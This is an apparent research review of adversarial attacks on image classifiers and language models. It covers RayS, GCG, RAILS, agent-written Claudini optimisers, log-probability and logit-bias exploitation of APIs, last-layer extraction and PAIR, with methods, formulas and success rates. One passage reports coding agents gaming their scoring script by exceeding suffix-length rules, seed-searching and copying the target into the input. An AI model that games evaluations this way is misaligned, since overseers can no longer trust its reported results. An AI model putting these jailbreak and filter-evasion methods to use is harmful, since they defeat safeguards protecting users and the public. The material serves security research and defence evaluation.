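RayS is a later label-only attack that shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount and flips the direction in rectangular blocks, much as Square Attack does using scores. It needed less than a tenth of HopSkipJump's queries for the same L∞ change. HopSkipJump's share of flagged queries results from spending over 90% of its queries on random points around the boundary, about half of which fall on the wrong side.

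Debenedetti and colleagues built variants of these attacks that made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. The RayS variant needed only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries as the original, but the HopSkipJump variant needed far more under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, it cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged queries from about 800 to over 1.1 million.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much more a flagged query costs an attacker than an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. At 1,000 times, the HopSkipJump variant would cost nearly twice as much as the original attack, and at 10,000 times it would cost about a quarter less. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) argues that attacks should suit whatever ratio applies, since ordinary label-only attacks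 treat both kinds of query as equally expensive and the stealthy ones treat unflagged queries as free.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on 200 pictures against a commercial filter for sexual images. This was harder than attacking a laboratory network, probably because the service accepted only ordinary image files, which store brightness in steps of 1/255. Many label-only attacks rely on much finer changes. Boundary Attack's median change on ResNet-50, about 0.0003 per pixel value, is less than a tenth of one step. Against the filter, RayS needed 172 flagged queries, and the stealthier variant 79, to reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so on a platform with the same rule an attacker would need about 25 accounts per image with RayS, or 12 with the variant.

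## Gradient attacks on language models: GCG and its successors

By 2023, attackers could fool an image classifier using only the labels it output, but the first reliable automatic attack on language models again needed the model's weights. People had found many jailbreaks by hand, while automatic searches had mostly failed, even with full access to the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG finds an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model answer when it would normally refuse. The suffix is mostly nonsense to a human reader.

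### Why gradients help less with text

A language model represents each token by an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Changing an embedding slightly to lower the attacker's loss produces a list that matches no token, so the attacker has to replace one token with another.

The gradient can still give a rough forecast of what a jump will do. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying the table of all embeddings by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, the multiplication has a gradient although the lookup does not. One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position:

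predicted change in loss = ∇L · (e_new − e_old)

Here the e's are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly between them, which is a poor assumption when they are far apart. Suppose each embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0. The loss there is 1 and the gradient is −2.

| Embedding of the new token | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
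|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | +3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| −1 | +2 | +3 |

The forecast ranks the token at 3 first, but that swap would quadruple the loss. The best choice is the token at 1. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the same fault in real, high-dimensional embeddings. The forecast depends on both direction and distance, so a faraway token can outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction.

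### How GCG works

GCG tries to find a suffix that makes the model begin its response by agreeing to a harmful request and restating it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a description of what the user wanted. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that started this way would usually go on to answer the request. They didn't use a full answer as the target because a request has many possible answers and the attacker can't know which one the model is most likely to give. Targeting only the first word was also risky because a suffix could get the model to say "Sure" by changing the subject.

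The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole target phrase y after the prompt x:

L(x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

If the three tokens of a target phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.43.

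GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, 20 tokens long in the original experiments, and repeats five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted fall in loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, each of which changes a single token.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts to get their actual losses.
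5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss.

In the one-number example, a shortlist of two would contain the tokens at 3 and 1, and step 4 would reject the token at 3. Because GCG uses the gradient only to build the shortlist, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) substitutes a predicted gradient at that stage and still uses forward passes to choose from the shortlist.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, which took 256,000 evaluations but only 500 gradients. Without the shortlist, testing every possible swap in a 20-token suffix would take 640,000 evaluations per step with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The search is still slow. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) needed about 1.5 hours on a high-end GPU for each run of 800 steps with 256 candidates, against a model with only four billion parameters.

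A variant searches for one universal suffix that works for many requests. It adds up the losses and gradients for several requests and brings in a new request only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. It can also add up gradients from several models if they divide text into the same tokens.

### Success rates on open models

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open chat models with seven billion parameters each: Vicuna, which had little safety training, and Meta's Llama 2, which had a lot. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older method that also uses gradients to shortlist tokens but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there.

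| Goal | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful string | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with a request, one suffix per request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with new requests, one universal suffix | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Both methods used the same number of evaluations, so the large difference on exact strings comes from spreading the candidates over all positions. Oddly, the universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for individual requests. This may be because the universal search tests each candidate on up to 25 requests and so uses far more computation to find its single suffix.

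Later tests on open models gave lower figures. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The success rate was 62.6% on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama model with one billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but size may not be the cause, because the three models come from different developers, were trained differently, and only the largest reasons before it answers. They also used only 100 candidates and 200 steps, less than a tenth of the original number of evaluations.

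Their comparison of judges is more informative. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 93.3% instead of 62.6% for the Qwen model, and 68.7% instead of 39.9% for the Llama model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack succeeded on 12.3% of requests for harmful code, three times the rate for ordinary harmful requests.

### Transfer to closed models

GCG became famous for its effect on commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two similar open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 new requests.

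| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success with any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The most quoted results are in the last row, where the attacker gets four tries per request. On PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any complied, so the 66.0% allows up to 32 tries per request. They suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna was an unusually good substitute model for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the results are weaker evidence about closed models in general.

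Transfer success on the closed models rose during the first half of the 500 search steps and then declined, although the loss on the open models never went back up. Suya and colleagues saw a similar early peak when they transferred images to an adversarially trained classifier.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the optimisation with the same combinations of open models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They used a classifier, instead of a search for refusal phrases, to measure how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers. Some suffixes transferred to models such as MPT-7B. For the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and one version of Starling, the average increase was zero, even on the requests used in the optimisation. Unlike Vicuna and Guanaco, these three models had gone through preference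 training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

Suffixes optimised on the preference-trained models did not transfer reliably either. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Three suffixes optimised on the larger model raised its rate of harmful responses by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They draw few conclusions from either result because OpenAI may have patched the models or added filters.

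In 2026, Hofer and colleagues tested newer models, using prompt injections against AI agents instead of jailbreaks. They optimised GCG strings on Qwen3-4B, selected 20 pairs of user task and attacker goal for which the attack worked on that model, and tried those strings on other models.

| Model | One string per task | Universal string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
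| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings were somewhat less effective on much larger Qwen models but still worked fairly often. They were almost useless outside the Qwen family, even though the test included only cases where the original attack had worked. An attacker can't count on a string made on a small open model to work against a leading closed one.

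### RAILS: random swaps instead of gradients

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. Hofer and colleagues replaced that shortlist with random tokens and changed nothing else. On two groups of agent tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the gradient version.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, an attack that uses random swaps. It needs the model's numerical outputs for the target phrase, but not its weights. In each round, RAILS makes random changes to the current suffix, measures the loss of every candidate and continues from the best.

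RAILS uses a stricter loss than GCG. GCG's loss can fall when later tokens of the target phrase become more likely, even if the model still opens with a refusal. RAILS combines this loss with one that gives every target token after the first mistake a large fixed penalty, so making the fifth token more likely does little to lower the combined loss until the first four are correct.

RAILS also keeps a record of every candidate, because a suffix with a very low loss may produce the target phrase and then a refusal, while one with a slightly higher loss may produce a full harmful answer. At the end of the search, it selects 100 candidates, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It runs them on the source model, uses a classifier to check the complete answers and sends up to 20 of the successful ones to the target model.

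RAILS succeeded on 90.2% of requests against Llama 2 and 92.7% against Llama 3, while published results for GCG were 43.9% and 9.0%. These figures overstate RAILS's advantage because it tries up to 20 suffixes per request and GCG tries one. Nurlanov and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on Llama 2, giving each method 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
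| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS with random swaps only | 42% ± 4 |
| Full RAILS without the stricter loss | 77% ± 1 |
| Full RAILS, one attempt | 78% ± 3 |
| Full RAILS | 80% ± 2 |

Random swaps alone worked about as well as gradient-guided ones, and the stricter loss added little. Nearly all of the improvement came from checking the model's complete answers to saved candidates. GCG could also save and check its candidates, but this comparison ran it without that step. The table is good evidence that the gradient contributes little to this kind of jailbreak, but it doesn't show that RAILS is the better search method.

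Doing without gradients also makes it easier to optimise a suffix on several models at once. A token gradient has one entry for each token in a model's vocabulary, so gradients from models with different vocabularies can't simply be added. RAILS adds only losses, so each model can split the text into tokens in its own way. Suffixes optimised on several open models succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% to GPT-4 Turbo. GCG's rates were 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5%. Short suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, though longer ones did best on the source model. All three targets were old by 2026, so these rates don't conflict with the failures that Hofer and colleagues found on newer models.

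### Claudini: attack algorithms written by AI agents

Two months after RAILS, another project found gradients much more useful. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code a library of more than 30 published attacks and told them to write better ones. In each round, an agent studied the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser and ran it through a scoring script with a fixed amount of compute. One series of runs produced 124 versions and another produced 189.

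Many published attacks include tricks specific to jailbreaking, which makes it hard to tell how good their search is. Panfilov and colleagues removed those tricks and gave the optimiser a neutral task, making a model output a random sequence of tokens. They measured the compute budget in arithmetic operations, allowing 10¹⁷ in the final test, and counted a backward pass as two forward passes. The table gives the average loss on new random targets (lower is better).

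| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS | 12.71 | 11.11 | 13.01 |
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, automatically tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, automatically tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Best agent-written method (version 82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

I-GCG is a later refinement of GCG. On the Qwen model, GCG's loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.05% for each target token, while the agent-written method's loss corresponds to about 76%. The agents developed their method on Qwen. It also beat GCG on two models that weren't used in its development, but it did slightly worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2.

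RAILS and the other gradient-free methods came near the bottom, probably because random tokens are a much harder target than an agreeable opening. A chat model already begins many of its answers with "Sure", and many suffixes can probably make it do so again, so random swaps will find one. A particular random sequence is extremely unlikely at the start, and few suffixes will produce it. RAILS may have an extra handicap here because its stricter loss gives little guidance until the first token is right.

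The optimisers also worked on real attacks. Panfilov and colleagues tried them on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker had to use a 20-token suffix to make the model print a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test prompts, while the best tuned existing method succeeded on 82%. The agents had never worked with this model or with prompt injection. In a separate run, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model used to check whether requests break a policy. Their best method got it to pass up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while existing methods stayed below 50%.

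Some of the reported gain depends on how well the researchers tuned the older attacks. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* gave the best existing method a 56% success rate against MetaSecAlign, so the agents' lead there has since shrunk from 44 percentage points to 18. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to compare new attacks with tuned versions of old ones.

The agents mostly recombined published ideas. Claude and Kimi K2.6 separately arrived at the same combination. The main method in it keeps a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, adjusts the weights by gradient descent and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. The attack can therefore follow the gradient in many small steps, whereas GCG uses the gradient only to choose candidate token swaps. The agents added a way of rescaling the gradient inside the network, then used most of their attempts to tune settings.

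Some of the agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the optimiser. After Claude ran out of legitimate improvements in one run, it made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started new runs from the best earlier suffix. This lowered the loss in development but didn't help on new targets. GPT-5.5 took a shortcut much earlier, noticing within eight attempts that it could copy the target sequence into the starting input. Panfilov and colleagues excluded these versions from their main comparisons.

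All of the agent-written methods need the target's weights. In the MetaSecAlign test, the optimiser also worked directly on token IDs, so some of its suffixes may split into different tokens once converted to text. The attack might therefore not work through an endpoint that accepts only text. Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding any candidate that changed when converted to text and back.

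### Weaknesses in the loss and the search

The random-token test doesn't cover one of GCG's main weaknesses, its choice of target. A fixed agreeable phrase may not suit the model under attack, and reaching it doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaced the phrase with a loss based on the model's own possible answers, which a judge scores for harmfulness. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The search and the gradient shortlist were still GCG's, so the improvement came from the loss. In the RAILS experiment, too, checking whole answers helped far more than any change to the swaps. However, the attack now depends on the judge, and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that automated judges can overestimate success rates by up to 213%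 compared with human judges.

GCG can get stuck because it changes one token at a time and follows the best candidate. Tan and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to escape, but saw no clear gain when GPT-4o judged the answers. Changing the position of the tokens helped more. In one group of tasks, Hofer and colleagues succeeded about 14% of the time with 15 optimised tokens before the injected instruction and 15 after it, compared with about 3% when all 30 were at the end.

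The starting point of the search can matter even more. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested Checkpoint-GCG, which attacks saved versions of a model from successive stages of its defence training. It starts each search from the suffix that worked on the previous version. Against a Llama 3 8B model trained to resist prompt injection, a single universal suffix succeeded on 75.3% of prompts. Standard GCG scored 0% on the same model with the same computing budget, so an evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the defence was robust. Few outsiders could run Checkpoint-GCG, however, because developers rarely release the intermediate versions it needs.

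## Attacks that used token probabilities, and how providers closed them off

An attacker who searches by swapping tokens at random doesn't need a model's weights, but does need a way to measure whether each swap helped. In 2023 and 2024, some commercial APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs send requests to a hosted model, returned enough token probabilities to do this. Attackers could therefore run these searches directly on closed models instead of hoping that a suffix found on an open model would also work on a closed one.

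Two API settings made these attacks possible. One returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens at each position in its answer. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens before softmax turned the logits into probabilities.

Suppose an attacker wants the answer to begin with "Sure" and tries three suffixes:

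| Suffix | Probability of "Sure" | Log-probability | Text that usually comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | −9.2 | A refusal |
| B | 0.1% | −6.9 | A refusal |
| C | 1% | −4.6 | A refusal |

All three suffixes produce refusals, so an attacker who sees only the text has no reason to prefer one. The log-probabilities show that C is the best starting point for the next change. Without them, the attacker would have to send suffix C about 100 times, on average, to see "Sure" once, and suffix A about 10,000 times.

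### Random search on GPT-4

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, built a jailbreak on this signal. All three had worked on Square Attack, and they used the same kind of random search on text:

1. Put the harmful request into a hand-written template that pushes the model towards an agreeable opening, and add a suffix of 25 tokens.
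2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
3. Query the model and read the log-probability of the target token, usually "Sure", as the first token of the answer.
4. Keep the change if that number rose, and return to step 2.

They allowed up to 10,000 rounds and ten restarts per request, or 100,000 queries in total, though one start was usually enough. For difficult requests, they began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier one, a technique they called self-transfer. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but the template alone usually got "Sure" onto that list.

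The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the answer 10 out of 10.

| Model | Template alone | Template, random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | 100% |

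Log-probabilities account for only part of these results. The template alone worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, without any search. On GPT-4o, the standard template scored 0% and random search barely improved it, so the attack worked only after Andriushchenko and colleagues had written a new template for that model. Changing the template also made the difference on R2D2, a model that its developers had trained to resist GCG. The full attack with the standard template succeeded on 12% of requests, while a template containing an example of the unwanted behaviour reached 90% before any search. Search was essential on Llama 2 7B, where it raised the success rate from 0% to about 50%, and self-transfer raised it further.

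The log-probabilities from OpenAI's models were also noisy. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, it returned different values, even with the random seed fixed and the temperature (which controls randomness in choosing each token) set to zero. A small apparent improvement could therefore be chance.

Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities, so random search could not run on its Claude models. Suffixes optimised on GPT-4 still succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests to Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but failed completely on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. The API also let customers prefill an answer, meaning that they wrote its first words and the model continued from there. An attacker could therefore supply in one request the agreeable opening that GCG has to search for a suffix to produce. Combined with the template, prefilling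 reached 100% on every Claude model tested, including Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Claude 2.1 took up to 100 attempts per request, and the judge wrongly counted some of its harmless answers as successes.

### GCG with queries in place of gradients

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried to make a closed model print an exact harmful string, which is harder than a jailbreak. An attacker might want this when another program will run the output as a command. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), replaces GCG's gradient-based shortlist with one based on scores from a small open model, called a proxy. In each round against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, they made 8,192 variants of the best prompt so far, each with one token changed at random, scored them on the open model Mistral 7B, and sent the best 32 to OpenAI.

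The proxy can help even if attacks optimised on it don't transfer to the target, because the attack queries the target to make the final choice among candidates. GCG strings optimised on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna never worked when Hayase and colleagues copied them to the 7-billion-parameter version. When they used the larger model only to filter candidates and queried the smaller one, 38.8% of the attacks succeeded.

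GCQ needs the probability of every token in the target string, including tokens far too unlikely to appear in the API's list, which then had five places. Logit bias solved this. The attacker adds a bias b to the token's logit, which lifts the token into the top five, reads its inflated probability p_b, and works backwards to the true probability:

p = p_b / (eᵇ(1 − p_b) + p_b)

For a token with a true probability of 0.1%, a bias of 6.9 multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so the API reports roughly 50%. Putting 0.5 and 6.9 into the formula recovers the original 0.1%. The attacker has to repeat this for each token of the target, so longer strings require more queries.

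Attacking 574 strings, with a limit of $1 per string, cost $80 in total. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of them for no more than 10 cents each and on 86.0% for no more than 20 cents. The adversarial prompt was 20 tokens long, and the success rate was 97.9% for strings of that length or shorter. When the researchers tried 39 longer strings with a 40-token prompt and a $2 limit, the attack succeeded on all of them.

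Much of this is due to the starting prompt, which consisted of copies of the target string. The model tended to continue the repetition, which solved 28% of the cases before the search began. Rando and colleagues regard a similar trick, asking a model to repeat harmful text, as uninformative. With random starting prompts, GCQ succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings. About 90% of the prompts GCQ found worked again on a second try.

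OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text for harmful content, was an easier target. It returned a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, so the attacker could minimise the sum of the scores without a proxy or any bias setting. One 20-token suffix, found with 2,000 requests, got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the filter. Without a suffix, about 34% of the full set got through.

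### Recovering part of the model

Attackers could also use log-probabilities to learn facts about a model that its developer kept secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used them to recover a model's last layer, a table of weights that turns an internal list of h numbers into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The model's width, h, often indicates its total size.

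The attack works because the vocabulary is much larger than h. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. Its last layer multiplies one internal number by (1, 0, 2, 1) and the other by (0, 1, 1, −1), then adds the results. The internal states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) give these logits:

- (1, 0, 2, 1)
- (0, 1, 1, −1)
- (2, 1, 5, 1)

The third list is twice the first plus the second. Every list from a further prompt will also be a combination of the first two, which shows that the width is 2. The first two lists also span the same space as the last layer. For a real model of width h, the attacker collects slightly more than h lists of logits and counts how many are independent.

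The API didn't return logits, but logit bias again made up for that. The attacker adds the same large bias B to four tokens, so that they appear in the top five together with the token R that would normally come first. If y stands for a reported log-probability and z for an original logit, then for each biased token i

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Each query therefore gives four logits relative to R. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full list takes about 25,000 queries.

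With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The recovered weights matched the true ones up to an unknown linear transformation, and OpenAI confirmed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld the numbers at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full last layers of those models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it. They saw no immediate practical use for a recovered last layer and no obvious way to reach earlier layers. The result matters mainly because nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a commercial language model of this kind.

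### The API changes of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's API had already stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt around September 2023. Before that, an attacker could append the target string to the prompt and score it in a single query. The bias method that replaced this approach needed more queries.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and they report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Hayase and colleagues date OpenAI's change to March 2024. After that, logit bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer affected the list of log-probabilities, so customers couldn't use it to make an unlikely token appear in the list.

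This slowed the attacks but did not make them impossible. An attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model produces that token, and the bias needed gives the token's logit. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the method that used log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the change made attacks like GCQ ineffective on OpenAI's models, while Hayase and colleagues say only that such attacks became much more expensive. Random search was unaffected because it uses the ordinary list of log-probabilities and never sets a bias.

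Fine-tuning services, which let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, have also leaked a signal that attackers could use.

### What endpoints offer in late 2026

Most of these openings have since closed on the newest models.

| Feature | Provider | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | OpenAI | Up to 20 tokens per position, only with reasoning turned off |
| | Anthropic | None as of 2024 |
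| | Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them; users report errors or no values from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash |
| Token bias | OpenAI | From −100 to 100 per token; support varies by model |
| Prefilled answer | OpenAI | No such setting |
| | Anthropic | Not on Claude 4.6 and later |
| Sampling controls | OpenAI | Temperature and top-p, only with reasoning turned off |
| | Anthropic | Defaults only on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8; adjustable on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
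| | Google | Temperature, top-p, top-k and seed on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI | Closed to new customers; active customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027 |

Top-p and top-k limit how many of the likeliest tokens the model may choose from.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its main chat interface, still lists log-probabilities and logit bias but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top-p from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can run without reasoning. OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026. *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its developer forum,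 quotes the final date from a company email.

Anthropic's restrictions have tightened from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either temperature or top-p but not both, according to *Request and Response*, AWS's page for its Claude customers. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error if either setting is changed from its default. The end of prefilling caused failures in other companies' software. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix that adds a user message when a conversation would otherwise end with the start of an answer.

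Google made log-probabilities available for Gemini, but users later reported that some newer models did not return them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way for developers to see which alternatives the model had considered. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that log-probabilities stopped working overnight on two preview models, with a message that the model did not support them. Another user, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older 2.5 Flash still returned them.

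### Security measures and side effects

Only the 2024 changes to logit bias and log-probabilities have a documented security purpose, and the evidence for that purpose comes from the researchers who reported the attack. The later restrictions arrived with new kinds of model. OpenAI's error message, quoted by a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, says that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", and OpenAI's GPT-6 guide gives no further reason. OpenAI does give security reasons for some other settings. For example, its chat reference says that the API adds random characters to streamed answers to protect against certain side-channel attacks, which infer information from details such as the size of each message.

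Reasoning models would in any case be hard to attack with random search, because the first visible word comes after a long passage of reasoning that may differ on every run. That word's probability would probably be a much noisier guide than it was on GPT-4. Sampling controls may also conflict with other features. Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that if a customer changes the sampling settings, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lose its watermark, a hidden statistical mark.

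Whatever the providers' motives, their restrictions took the same information from honest testers as from attackers. If a model has a 0.1% chance of starting a dangerous answer, a tester with log-probabilities may be able to see this in one query, while a tester who sees only text needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once. Testers who can't prefill an answer also can't check directly whether a model recovers after a bad start, and those who can't lower the temperature have less control over random variation between runs.

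Ordinary developers also lost useful tools. The user whose Gemini previews stopped returning log-probabilities appears to have been using the model as a classifier, where each label's probability serves as a confidence score. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another developer describes trying for almost a year to use the feature in several projects, with only intermittent access.

Carlini and colleagues had suggested narrower defences that would have spared most of these users. One was to refuse only requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which would have made their attack about ten times as expensive. Another was to replace the logit bias setting with a list of forbidden tokens. Neither defence would have stopped random search, which needs only the log-probabilities.

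## Prompt-only attacks written by another model: PAIR, TAP and trained attackers

Without log-probabilities, a person or program has to read the target's refusals to tell which came closest to an answer. From 2023, researchers increasingly gave this work to other language models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge model scores how fully the answer meets the forbidden request. The attacker model then receives the answer and score and writes another prompt.

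In this loop, the judge's score replaces the loss used in GCG, and the attacker model's proposed changes replace the gradient. The attacker model can use information that a single score omits, such as which part of a request the target rejected. But the next prompt isn't guaranteed to be better.

### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, called their version of the loop Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR:

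1. The attacker model, whose instructions describe the forbidden goal, writes a short assessment of its last attempt and a new prompt.
2. The target answers that prompt in a fresh conversation, with no record of earlier attempts.
3. The judge marks the answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If it is not a jailbreak, the program adds the prompt, answer and score to the attacker model's conversation and returns to step 1.

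Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations, or streams, for each request, with at most three steps in each, so the limit was 90 queries per request. The "twenty queries" in the title refers to what PAIR often needed, but the average was higher on several models. The table gives their results on 100 harmful requests, using Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker.

| Target | Success rate | Average queries per success |
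|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

A PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a high-end GPU and about 256,000 evaluations. In the same tests, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% of requests to Llama 2. Zou and colleagues had measured a 56% success rate for GCG on Llama 2 using different requests and a looser definition of success, so measured success rates evidently depend as much on the test as on the attack.

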